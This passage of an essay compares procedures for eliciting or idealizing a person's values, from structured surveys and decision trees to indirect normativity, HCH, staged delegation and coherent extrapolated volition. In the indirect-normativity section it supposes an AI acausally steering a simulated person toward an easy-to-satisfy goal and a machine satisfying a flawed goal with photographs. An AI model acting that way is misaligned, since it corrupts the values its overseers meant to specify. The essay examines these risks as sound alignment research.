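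According to Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people construct specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues they can find, rather than making their values up out of nothing. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe an experiment that shows the difference between the two. Researchers asked people how serious various kinds of death were for society, compared with a standard loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same ratios. On average, they rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, and the two sets of ratings across 34 causes of death had a correlation of 0.94. So people had fairly firm views about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values their ratings implied differed by a factor of 100.

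Ruth may be in a similar position. She might be quite sure that a child's life matters more than a workshop yet have no idea how much money she should give up.

Gregory and colleagues concluded that someone who asks about such values should work like an architect, not like an archaeologist who digs up what is already there. They had in mind surveys that put a price on environmental damage, often so that a court can make the polluter pay. Their own method has four steps, which they illustrate with a pollutant dumped into Lake Michigan:

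1. The analyst finds out what matters about the lake. Experts supply facts, such as how many fish would die, and small groups of affected citizens say why those facts matter to them. The groups should disagree with each other, so an environmental organization and the local Chamber of Commerce might both take part.
2. Participants score the outcomes on each scale from 0 to 100, for example the number of dead fish per acre of beach, and say how much the scales matter relative to one another.
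3. The analyst combines the scores into a total and converts it to dollars.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which of them affect the total most.

The second step includes consistency checks. If someone has said that a full improvement on scale A is twice as good as one on scale B, and that B is four times as good as C, the analyst asks whether A is eight times as good as C. If she says no, she has to revise at least one of her answers, and she decides which.

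Breaking a question into parts helps because people have trouble keeping many considerations in mind at once. *When Values Conflict* makes this point about both individuals and political debates, and adds that structured analysis can keep a wider range of values in view. Ruth may forget the boats on a day when she has seen a photograph of a sick child, and forget the child on a day when she has finished varnishing a hull. A good set of questions would bring up both on either day.

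Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code" for this kind of work, describing faults that can arise while people construct a preference and giving guidelines for reducing them. The right code depends on what the measurement is for. A researcher trying to predict what Ruth will do with her savings on Friday might want her to answer in a hurry, because she may well be in a hurry then, but hurrying her would be a fault if the aim were to learn her considered values.

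Such methods have had some practical use, though not on anything as large as a person's whole set of values. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, describe two forums that drew out the values of members of the West German public on long-term energy policy. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes first steps toward applying the building code with two managers of oyster habitats. The work targeted the prominence effect, a tendency to let the most important feature of an option dominate a choice. The managers' final weights seemed free of this effect, but the test was very small.

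McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people must construct preferences at least some of the time, and that what matters is whether they do it reasonably. So values built during questioning aren't necessarily irrational. They also note that standard tests of consistency assume that the way a choice arises tells the person nothing relevant, but often it does. If a superintelligent advisor chooses to ask about animals, Ruth might sensibly infer that animals are worth thinking about.

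This work supports structure, but not Gloor's tree as it stands. Gregory and colleagues want the affected people to supply the list of values, and a record of the process that others can examine. Ruth's tree gives her someone else's list, lets her answer each question only once, and doesn't show her the rule that turns answers into a category. A balanced procedure would also show her the considerations on each side, which a bare quiz doesn't do.

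The theory also gives the designer more responsibility. If Ruth already had her values, a bad question could only lead to an inaccurate report of them, but if she builds them as she answers, it can shape the values themselves. Gregory and colleagues accept that every method, including theirs, affects the values it elicits, and they rely on the record to show how.

### What Ruth cannot say, and cannot see

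Perhaps Ruth thinks a beautiful old boat ought to exist even if nobody ever sails it. That view doesn't concern her own welfare or that of strangers or animals, so it fits none of the eight categories. The advisor would still assign her one, and the result wouldn't show how badly it fits. Keswani and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated people who followed if-then rules and modeled them with a program that could only add up weights. At best, the program could find the weights that came closest to the rules.

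A defender of the tree can reply that every list is incomplete, including the one in Ruth's head when she sits in the quiet house. But she can add a missing value to that list when she notices it. Gregory and colleagues recommend wide consultation, which would make omissions rarer, and consulting a few boat restorers might have prevented this one.

A closer parallel to the deleted categories is that their analyst may exclude things, such as anger at the company that caused a spill, because the law in question makes blame irrelevant to the size of the damages. However, that exclusion rests on a public statute, and the analyst can keep the excluded item in the model as a separate entry so that everyone can see what difference it makes. Ruth's designer has no statute to support its choice of admissible values, and it leaves no entry for her to look at.

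Forced answers also hide doubt, because someone who is barely inclined to say yes is put in the same category as someone who is certain. When people can refuse a question, many do. Gregory and colleagues cite a study of air quality in which 35% of respondents either wouldn't say what they would pay or said zero, although they showed on other scales that they valued the improvement strongly. Many people may think that the polluter should pay, and a yes-or-no question about paying would not have shown that.

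Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that ethical values in particular fit badly with direct, emotionally neutral questions and answers, and suggests indirect and story-like methods instead. A designer could put a short story before each question, but a story that moves people can also slant their answers.

Forcing an answer can have benefits too. Some people discover which way they lean only when they have to choose, and a person who is always allowed to say "it depends" can avoid thinking about anything difficult. The advisor could also report how often Ruth's repeated answers differed, because the majority vote alone doesn't show her doubt.

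The defender has a good reply to the complaint that Ruth can't see where her answers lead. If she knew that a yes about strangers would mean losing the workshop, she might say no just to keep it. Teachers sometimes mark exams without looking at the names for a similar reason. But not knowing where her answers lead also keeps Ruth from catching mistakes. If she said yes about promises because she was thinking of a dinner invitation, she would probably see the problem as soon as she read "break promises when that does more good" in her category, but by then the tree would have ended.

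### Repairs and what they cost

A "neither" option would let Ruth express doubt, but the guarantee would then cover only the values she has settled. With three possible answers to each question, the number of endings rises from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ, so her small tree would have 27 and a tree of ten questions would have 59,049. The designer can still write an admissible ending for each, but many will leave questions open, such as "keeps promises, undecided about strangers", and the designer can't control how Ruth later resolves them.

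Letting people skip questions creates another problem in an adaptive tree. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts expected information gain for the chance that a question goes unanswered, which makes sense for a survey. Suppose Ruth would always answer the animals question but skip the strangers question 40% of the time, and that a skip told the advisor nothing. The expected gain from the strangers question would fall from 1 bit to 0.6, below the 0.72 bits from the animals question. The advisor would then put off the question that troubles her most. It could avoid this by treating a skip as a sign that she needs more time or information.

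Sometimes a partial answer is enough. *Preference Programming* surveys methods that accept incomplete preferences and still recommend an option when they can, often because that option is best however the person might fill in the rest. Ruth may not know exactly how much a stranger's welfare counts compared with hers, but she may be sure that it counts at least a tenth as much. If the money would do fifty times as much good for strangers as for her, giving it away would be at least five times better on any weight she would accept, so she could decide about the workshop without settling on an exact weight.

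Showing Ruth the endings in advance leaves the closed list intact, so she still can't reach an inadmissible category. But it would give her a good deal of control over the result, because she could pick the ending she likes and answer accordingly. That weakens the protection against unintended results, since she might hastily choose the most flattering description. The designer would also have to defend the list, and would find it harder to exclude something quietly, because Ruth could read all the endings and might notice what is missing. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the tree deals with a person's own values.

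A milder version hides the endings until Ruth has finished, then shows her which category she would have reached by changing any one answer, which gives three alternatives in her tree. This resembles the last step of the method Gregory and colleagues proposed, and it would help her find the answer she most needs to reconsider.

Ruth can use that only if the advisor lets her go back. She could then correct slips and test whether the order of the questions matters. The list of endings would stay closed, but the designer would lose control over when she stops. In a small tree, she could try every path and learn all the endings. She might keep going until she found a category she liked, or until she was too tired to care which one she accepted. The designer could limit how often she goes back, but that might cut her off just as she found her mistake.

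None of these changes would help with the boat that nobody sails. For that, Ruth needs an answer such as "my values aren't here" and a chance to say what they are. If the advisor must accept whatever she writes, the guarantee no longer holds. If the advisor can decide whether her new category counts, the guarantee is only as good as that decision.

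## Fixed steps with free content: indirect normativity, HCH and delegation by stages

A designer could also fix only how the thinking proceeds, such as how long it lasts and who takes over from whom, and accept whatever the participants conclude, without supplying questions, categories or a list of endings. The beautiful boat that nobody sails is not a problem for this design, because Ruth can write that it matters, but she could also write something fanatical.

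Most designs of this kind come from people who want to give a powerful AI a goal. They don't know how to write down what is good, so they describe a process of reflection and make its result the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Its proponents have to be precise, because a machine can't do much with "what Ruth would want after careful thought" until someone specifies where she is thinking and for how long.

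### One person in a sealed room

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) specified a goal that he thought was the first to be both precise and "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

The construction has three steps. First, the designer makes a mathematical model of a person, for example by recording how Ruth responds to many sights and sounds and taking the simplest model that fits the record. Second, the designer describes a hypothetical room where the modeled Ruth has centuries to think and a computer far more powerful than anyone could build. Third, the designer gives the machine the goal of maximizing U, which is whatever utility function the modeled Ruth finally writes down.

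Nobody has to run the procedure that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, compares the definition to that of the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it, but the number is exactly defined and mathematicians can estimate it closely. The machine could similarly guess that Ruth would not spend three centuries thinking and then ask for everyone to be killed. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends a related plan on these grounds, arguing that an AI can start with a definition that firmly picks out someone's values, without a description of them, and work out the rest as it learns more about the world.

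Inside the room, Ruth is about as free as she was in the quiet house, and she could even use the computer to design a wiser successor. But the designer has already decided which person goes into the room, at what age, what the room is like and how long she stays. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these decisions look technical but are ethical. For instance, hungry people tend to be less generous and to think less clearly, which is a reason to build the model without hunger, but people who have never been hungry may find it harder to care about those who are. Ruth might also do her best thinking while sanding a hull, and after a century in a room without boats she might stop caring about them.

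The blog post criticizes Christiano for replacing "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", a question it says nobody has useful intuitions about. That seems too harsh, because someone can reasonably think that 300 years would be better than an afternoon without knowing whether 400 would be better still, and the post acknowledges that Ruth's views might eventually settle. If they don't, the length matters a great deal, and so does any small mistake in U. Suppose Ruth's final definition of a restored boat accidentally also covers a convincing photograph of one. A person would hardly notice the mistake, but a powerful machine would probably make photographs because they are easier to produce.

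Another early objection was that the machine might influence the person in the room. Ruth would probably want to use her computer to simulate what the machine would do with a draft of U before she commits to it. If the simulation is accurate, what she sees depends on how the real machine makes decisions. The machine could therefore get her to adopt an easy draft by acting appealingly whenever her draft was easy to satisfy and alarmingly whenever it was hard. Decision theorists call this acausal influence, because it works through her prediction of the machine and requires no signal from it.

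One reply was that the person in the room should take no input from the machine, avoid simulating it, and write her answer blind. That would work, but she would lose the best test of her draft. The rule also has to bind someone who has had centuries to become cleverer than the designer and who may decide that looking is now safe. The designer would have to trust her or restrict what she may think about, and restricting her would give up some of the freedom that made the design attractive.

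The actual Ruth has no part in this once the machine is running. If she objects to what it is doing, the machine treats her objection only as more evidence about what the hypothetical Ruth would have written.

### Many copies with a day each

Christiano later described a procedure that uses copies of a person in place of the centuries. A person has a limited time, say one day, to answer a question. She can pass smaller questions to copies of herself, who work under the same rules and can delegate in turn. He named the procedure HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In 2016 he thought it was the best way yet to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he also thought it had plenty of problems.

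He had already put the idea in mathematical form in an essay, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a function that gives an answer to every question. Let R(Q, J) be the answer Ruth would give to question Q after a few days of work, if she could ask J anything she liked along the way. Then J represents her considered judgment if, for every Q,

J(Q) = R(Q, J)

When this holds, consulting her own considered judgments gives Ruth no reason to change them. Christiano points out that at least one such J always exists, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, as long as answers can be random. Randomness can be necessary. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question Ruth always gives the opposite of J's answer. Then neither "yes" nor "no" satisfies the equation. But if J's answer is yes with probability p, Ruth's is yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is one half.

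There can also be too many solutions. If Ruth repeats whatever J tells her, every J satisfies the equation, so the definition doesn't single one out. She avoids this by passing on only questions that are smaller than the one she received, so that every chain ends in a question she can answer alone. In Christiano's chess example, she finds out whether White can win from a position by asking the same question about each position White could move to. She needs no help at checkmate, and if she takes care with drawn games, her answers will be perfect all the way back to the first move. Moral questions are harder to rank by size. "Do I owe strangers anything?" has fewer words than "Should I give this money away?", but Ruth may need to answer the second before she can make sense of the first.

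Suppose she tries anyway, and asks whether her savings should go to the workshop or to preventing malaria. She divides this among three copies, each of whom consults two more:

- How much good would the money do against malaria?
  - How many deaths would it prevent? *About five.*
  - Could the charity waste it? *Some of it, but I have allowed for that.*
  - Answer passed up: *It would probably save five children.*
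- What would I lose without the bigger workshop?
  - Could I keep working in the old one? *Yes, on small boats.*
  - Would I mind? *Yes, for years.*
  - Answer passed up: *I would lose the large boats and a good deal of pleasure, but not my trade.*
- How much may strangers ask of me?
  - Would I blame a friend who spent her savings on her craft? *No.*
  - Would I blame a friend who never gave anything? *Yes.*
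  - Answer passed up: *They may ask for something, but not for everything I have saved.*

The first Ruth reads the three answers and decides to give away a third of the money and build a smaller extension. Ten Ruths have worked on this decision and it looks sensible, but the copy who was asked about a friend's savings didn't know that five children were involved. She probably pictured an ordinary friend with an ordinary hobby, and might have answered differently if she had known. The third branch therefore answered a slightly different question from the one intended.

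Ruth can repair this mistake by including the figure in the question, which can be as long as a gigabyte in Christiano's version. She could also ask a copy whether any of the answers should change the others. Both repairs depend on her suspecting a connection between the parts, but some insights consist of noticing a connection one didn't suspect. Others, like the one Carlsmith's Denny needed about his piano, come from vivid imagining, and a copy who reports only the words "five children" hasn't passed on the imagining.

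The size of the tree doesn't solve this. With ten levels, ten questions per copy and a day each, HCH contains about 1.1 billion copies, who together do three million years of work. One optimistic guess in the discussion of Christiano's post was that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. But no copy thinks for more than a day, and a change of heart that takes a year of nursing malaria patients doesn't obviously divide into days. Defenders can reply that everyone thinks in fragments, since Ruth also goes to bed with a problem unsolved and picks it up the next morning. But she wakes up with the mood and half-formed doubts of the evening before, as well as her notes.

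Christiano raises a different worry, that the person may not be good enough to begin with. A four-year-old who could consult his own considered judgment about political economy would still have nothing useful to say, because he wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. Adults do think to ask this, so Christiano suspects they have passed a threshold beyond which more consultation keeps improving the answer. This is plausible for chess, but with values it is hard to tell an adult who has passed the threshold from one who, like Kant on women, only believes he has.

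He also describes an answer that spreads like a virus, because anyone who reads it repeats it as her own answer to whatever question she was working on. Such an answer would satisfy the equation perfectly. He thinks a case this extreme is unlikely, but a search through every possible argument may well turn up some that are very persuasive and wrong. He proposes checking everything in great detail, with further copies asking whether each step could introduce an error. This helps only if checking removes more errors than it adds.

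In HCH, each copy controls her own small part, and the Ruth at the top can reject the final answer, but none of them sees the whole tree. The version in Christiano's essay uses a machine to predict what the copies would answer. About one time in a hundred, chosen at random, the real person does the work herself. This trains the machine and might also let her notice that something had gone wrong.

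### Trusting tomorrow's self

Christiano came to prefer a procedure that takes place in the real world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mostly discuss how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows. In an appendix, they suppose that this problem has been solved, at least for plain factual questions that a person can understand, and ask how someone could then tell the AI what to aim for. Ruth can't just ask it which future is best, because it might have to explain ideas she doesn't have, for example about whether some alien form of life matters morally.

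So they ask her for something easier. The AI describes various ways her next 24 hours could go, and she says which of the resulting Ruths she would most trust to make decisions. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably choose the one who has eaten. The AI then predicts which of her own possible successors *that* Ruth would choose, and so on through a long sequence of delegates. The last one judges what the AI ought to do today. Anyone in the sequence may choose someone else she thinks is wiser, or hand over to a machine, but by default she picks a slightly later version of herself.

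The designer fixes the question, which is always whom to trust next, and the size of each step. Everything else is left open, including what the delegates read, whom they talk to, and what they end up valuing. During this process, the AI doesn't need to know much about their conclusions. Its main tasks are to keep people safe and to acquire resources and influence that they can use once they have worked out what they want.

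The steps are small because people judge small changes better than large ones. If Ruth saw a film of herself in thirty years, living among unfamiliar customs and devoted to a cause she had never heard of, she couldn't tell whether she had grown wise or joined a cult. Ruth in twenty-nine years could tell much more easily. Today's Ruth therefore only has to trust tomorrow's Ruth, who is nearly the same person, to choose the next step well.

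When someone asked Christiano what was wrong with the 2012 version, he named two main problems. First, a machine might be clever enough to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal, in which case the definition wouldn't guide it. The questions in the newer version are about people in the near future and about gaining and keeping influence, which any power-seeking machine would have to be able to answer anyway. The second problem, which worried him less, was that a hypothetical person in a sealed room lives very differently from anyone real and might reach bad conclusions as a result. Ideally, he said, none of the delegates should be able to tell that they are deciding anything unusual. A Ruth who realized that she was a hypothetical person in charge of the future might no longer think like Ruth.

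The newer version has its own problem. If the AI takes a wrong turn early on, later delegates are supposed to say so, which lets it choose a different path today. But suppose Ruth, on the wrong path, has a husband and a boat she loves. Reporting the mistake would in effect be a vote for a world in which that version of her never exists, so she might say that everything is fine. Christiano acknowledged that it wasn't clear how to handle this.

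### How small errors add up

Christiano and colleagues compare the sequence of delegates to a bucket brigade, a line of people who pass buckets of water along to put out a fire. If each person spills some water, little may reach the fire.

Suppose each day's Ruth gives a stranger's welfare 0.01% less weight than the Ruth of the day before. No one could detect such a change, and every handover would look excellent. But the weight would be down to about 69% of its original value after ten years and about 16% after fifty (0.9999^18,262). Random changes would partly cancel out, but this one always goes in the same direction, as changes caused by growing richer or more comfortable might. Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, has made the related argument that a person could endorse every step and still arrive at values that would have horrified her at the start.

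Comparing each Ruth with the one from ten years earlier would show how far her values had drifted, but not whether the drift was a mistake. If Ruth came to care a little more about animals every day for fifty years, the comparison would show an equally large change, and she might be very glad of it. The earlier Ruth can't tell us whether the drift was a mistake either, because her successors were supposed to know better than she did.

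Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because people already face it in ordinary life. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have no other way of becoming wiser. A cautious person can still take small, familiar steps. This is a fair answer to the objection that the design makes things worse than ordinary life, but ordinary life is a rather low standard for a procedure that may determine what a powerful machine does.

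Wei Dai is more pessimistic here too. He thinks that without experiments or proofs to check ideas against, human thinking tends to diverge, as it has in politics and religion, and that people may need a lot of outside help to correct their errors. Christiano has argued that the delegates don't have to solve the hard problems soon, so long as they can get a little wiser without losing what they care about. They could then leave the rest to people better equipped than themselves. The example of the stranger's weight suggests that the difficult part is not losing what they care about.

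Another problem is that a person looking only one day ahead may not recognize manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. A viewer watches a ten-second advertisement that seems ordinary at the time, and five years later decides that making paperclips is a wonderful way to spend a life.

They propose to compare versions of the person who saw different advertisements. Beforehand, she wouldn't have cared which of the many advertisements she saw. If nearly all the versions who saw another advertisement think that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, the AI can discount the single version who disagrees, without having to understand how her advertisement worked.

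They also give a case in which the majority would be wrong. Suppose that people stay sane only in roughly the usual air and slowly go mad in anything else. Most possible atmospheres would then produce mad people, and counting versions would make madness the considered view. To avoid this, they add an exception for conditions close to those humans have always lived in. Another difficulty seems at least as serious for a method of reflection. Suppose Ruth picks up one of a thousand books more or less at random, and it happens to be the only one about whether animals can suffer. The Ruth who read it disagrees with the other 999, just as the paperclip maker does. Telling the two cases apart requires a view about which influences are good, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

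### When the machine does the reflecting

In each design so far, a person, real or simulated, makes choices along the way. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a machine would instead work out what all of humanity would want after reflection, and act where the results agree.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the version for a single person. It starts from the way she makes decisions now and changes it by giving her more knowledge, time to consider more arguments, better self-understanding and more self-control. Two examples show what this is meant to achieve. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone else, who is campaigning to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, would stop if he saw a printout of his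 emotions and noticed how much bitterness was in it.

Ruth makes no decisions during the process, and in a strict sense she doesn't reflect. The machine uses her mind as it is today and follows the designer's directions. She doesn't have to plan experiments, and she can't lock something in out of boredom. But the designer must also decide what counts as an improvement. The extra arguments mustn't be "hacking my brain", so the designer has to decide where persuasion becomes hacking. If more self-control would make Ruth more generous and more knowledge would make her more cynical, the designer also has to decide how much of each to add and in what order. A simulated Ruth in Christiano's room would make these choices herself.

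An early critic also questioned whether the results would be coherent, since a tiny change in the extrapolation's starting point might change its result. The machine could run the extrapolation many times and report how often the runs agreed. If they disagreed, it could do nothing or follow a tie-breaking rule that the designer had written. More generally, Carlsmith worries that perhaps no single way of idealizing a person deserves special authority.

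Armstrong's own 2019 proposal avoids long reflection almost entirely. He starts from what he calls partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as thinking it would be better if this boat didn't rot, other things being equal. The machine collects these, partly by asking brief hypothetical questions, and combines them into a utility function by rules set in advance. The rules also account for preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be less vain.

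The designer's choice of rules can determine the result even when Ruth supplies all the preferences. Suppose her partial preferences give the malaria nets a strength of 3 and the workshop a strength of 2, so the nets win. She would also prefer not to be swayed by photographs, and a photograph prompted much of her concern about malaria. If the designer's rule for such wishes halves the strength of her preference for the nets, it falls to 1.5 and the workshop wins. If the rule reduces it by only a quarter, it falls to 2.25 and the nets still win.

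Partial preferences also come from familiar situations, and the machine will eventually have to apply them to unfamiliar ones. Armstrong has worked on this as a separate problem. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI research, introduces it with the question of whether a picture of some novel combination of sausage and bread contains a hot dog. Ruth's concern for strangers would raise the same kind of question if some of the strangers were simulations. In the quiet house, Ruth would decide the new case herself, but under Armstrong's proposal the machine has to extend the concept for her unless it stops to ask.

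Armstrong's method and the decision tree are closer to each other than either is to the sealed room, even though Armstrong doesn't use a list of endings. In both methods, the person supplies fairly quick judgments and someone else's rule turns them into a set of values. Coherent extrapolated volition allows much more change than either, but gives the real Ruth even less to do. So how much a procedure can change a person's values is a poor guide to how much control she has over the change.

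The table compares the procedures on each of the things a designer can fix. "Ruth" means the real person unless it says otherwise.

| Procedure | Questions and their order | Answers that count | Information | When it stops | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet house | Ruth chooses | Any precise set of values | Whatever Ruth asks for | When Ruth decides | Ruth, at any time |
| Indirect normativity (2012) | A simulated Ruth chooses | Any utility function | What she knows and can compute, with nothing from outside | After a period the designer sets | The simulated Ruth only |
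| HCH | Ruth asks the first question; copies choose the rest | Anything that fits the length limit | What the question contains, plus what each copy can find out in her time | When each copy's time runs out | Each copy within her part; Ruth at the end |
| Delegation by stages | The designer fixes one question, whom to trust next | Any successor the AI can foresee | Ordinary life, plus facts the AI can explain | After a long sequence that the designer sets | Each delegate, for one step |
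| Coherent extrapolated volition | The machine follows the designer's directions | Whatever the extrapolation produces | Whatever the machine adds | When the designer's rule is satisfied | Nobody, unless the designer adds a veto |
| Armstrong's synthesis | The machine asks brief questions under the designer's rules | Preferences Ruth already has | Very little that is new | When the rules have combined everything | Ruth, through her preferences about her preferences |
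| Decision tree | The designer chooses | Yes or no, leading to a listed category | Whatever the designer puts in the questions | At the end of the path | The designer, beforehand |

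## The view that no procedure can settle a person's values

Suppose Ruth could go through every procedure in that table, and the results differed. After the quiet house she gives the money away, after the decision tree she buys the bigger workshop, and in HCH the top copy splits the money between the two. Joe Carlsmith doesn't think there has to be a fact about which result shows what she really values. Idealizing subjectivism, which he set out in *On the limits of idealized values*, had been roughly his own best guess. He still thinks a person can be wrong about how to get what she wants, but he came to doubt that any imagined process of reflection has authority over what she should want, unless she decides to give it that authority.

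### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists struggle to explain why a person's values after reflection should count for more than her present ones. People who want to know the time prefer to ask someone with good eyesight and a working clock, because that person is more likely to be right. A moral realist can defend careful reflection in the same way, but a subjectivist can't, because on her view there is nothing to get right until the reflection has produced a result. Enoch suspected that subjectivists appeal to idealized desires rather than actual ones mainly to avoid embarrassing verdicts, such as that a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has good reason to drink it.

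David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) probably gives the best reply. Attitudes are about something, and a man who wants a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin does not want petrol. Accurate information connects his attitudes to his actual options, so subjectivists have their own reason to require it. This justifies telling Ruth the facts about malaria, and perhaps showing her a ward. But it doesn't help her if she knows all this and is still torn, which is when the choice of procedure matters most.

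### A mind that knows everything

If accurate information is good, complete information might be best. It also seems like a standard a designer could set without asking Ruth's opinion of it. Carlsmith feels the appeal, since a person who knows everything can't be hesitating because she has missed a fact, and what remains is for her to decide.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had already doubted that one mind could use so much information. To compare the lives open to her, Ruth would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lived them one after another and remembered them all, her memories of the earlier lives would change what the later ones were like. She couldn't learn what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known another way of life, for example, while remembering being a surgeon in Chicago. If she instead forgot each life before starting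 the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have thousands of conflicting outlooks, and it isn't clear which she would use to compare the lives.

Connie Rosati (1995) made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. What a life is like depends on the character of the person who leads it, and some characters are incompatible. Anyone who could appreciate every possible life might be so unlike Ruth that Ruth would have no reason to care about her recommendations. Gloor's simulated copies avoid part of the problem, since a different copy can live each life, but someone still has to read the copies' reports and choose.

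Carlsmith assumes that a version of him with full information is possible and asks whether he would trust it. He guesses that it would be more like a god than a well-traveled Joe, and pictures a "galaxy Joe" with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something no human concept covers. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Galaxy Joe might be seeing something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he might have turned into an alien with human ancestry. Carlsmith doubts that any further fact decides between the two.

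He adds that someone deciding whether to have an old dog put down wouldn't normally consult a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as the dog. A natural reply is that the dog never wanted to understand more, whereas Ruth asked for the quiet house. But this makes the authority of full information depend on Ruth's wish for it, so the standard is no longer independent of her attitudes.

Full information would also include every book. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. He considers himself an altruist, and he learns that it would convert him too. He is inclined to call this brainwashing, though after reading the novel he would call it an insight. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who can talk people into anything. But this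 test would also count people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in, which seems harmless, and it would miss the novel if the novel works because of its content.

Even someone who had read the whole library would still have conflicts to settle. Carlsmith argues that if Ruth can't work out what to want for its own sake from incomplete knowledge, she can't work it out from complete knowledge either. The designer therefore has to add rules, such as how much a simple theory should count against a strong intuition, or how her copies should vote. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested to him borrowing standards that work in subjects with right answers. For example, simplicity is useful in physics, so it might be useful in ethics. Carlsmith asks why a good way of finding the truth should govern a subject where, by assumption, there is no independent truth to find. He seems to be right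 about simplicity, but the case for consistency is stronger, because a person with contradictory aims will have trouble acting on them, whatever they are.

### Asking Ruth, or asking a wiser Ruth

Carlsmith finds three problems with having the designer use the procedure that Ruth favors now. First, Ruth may be as torn about procedures as she is about malaria. If she trusts long solitude on Monday and her friends on Tuesday, telling her to choose between them by her favorite method doesn't help, because she has no settled favorite.

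Second, the approach gives Ruth's opinions about reflection power over all her other opinions. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. Most people would side with the wish, but both are desires, and the wish doesn't obviously have authority over the other desire just because it is about that desire. Third, under this approach Ruth could no longer be wrong about procedures. Yet someone might favor a procedure that locks in his beliefs before he has learned much, and his friends would want to say that he wouldn't choose it if he thought harder.

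The designer could therefore use the procedure that a wiser Ruth would favor. But someone has to say how she became wiser, and the answer is circular if it is "in the way a wiser Ruth would choose". The designer could instead require only that Ruth approve of the procedure once she has been through it. That requirement is far too easy to meet, or as Carlsmith writes, "Self-ratification is too cheap." A person who has become an egoist will approve of the novel, and anyone able to brainwash Ruth could presumably make her grateful for it.

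*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) uses two ordinary choices to show that later approval is weak evidence of having chosen well. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love that child so much that she prefers having had it to having had any other. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. If later approval were the test, Deborah could conceive now despite her excellent reason to wait, and Cheragh would have no acceptable option.

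Rosati proposed a way out of the circle in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Roughly, the idealized Ruth's advice counts if Ruth would care about it under ordinary good conditions, when she is calm, awake and sober, and isn't ignoring readily available facts. These conditions are modest enough that they don't need a further ideal to explain them. This looks like the most sensible stopping place anyone has offered. It would rule out the egoist novel for an altruist who, under those conditions, wants nothing to do with it.

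Carlsmith's worry still applies to it, because he can always ask why the checking should stop there. If someone told him that his values were whatever ten copies of him would conclude in a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step for another thousand, he would ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. In practice people stop somewhere. The regress matters only to someone who wants the procedure to *define* what is valuable, since that person needs a reason why this procedure and not the next is the definition. Ruth may also still be torn between the two procedures she started with, even when she is calm and sober.

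### The choices inside every design

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds. Gloor lists choices that someone must make before reflection can begin, none of which has a neutral option.

- **Company.** Years alone could make Ruth lonely and bored. If she brings people along, she may want to impress them, or absorb their values because she loves them.
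- **Self-alteration.** She could make herself cleverer or give herself new emotions, but she would have to decide whether she still trusts the person who results.
- **Competition.** Gloor takes from Wei Dai the observation that much human debate is also a contest to look intelligent, loyal or rich. Without the contest Ruth might think more honestly. She might also drift toward extreme values that she could never have motivated herself to live by at home.
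- **Urgency.** Some people devote themselves to a cause out of something like desperation. With the outside world on pause, choosing values may feel less like a mission than like finally writing a novel.
- **Order.** Arguments have to arrive in some sequence, so the result may show path dependence.
- **Framing.** Even an advisor that tries to be neutral has to choose its words.

The decision tree's designer still makes all these choices, mostly by leaving things out. A person who answers twenty questions in an afternoon, for example, does so alone, without new emotions and in one fixed order.

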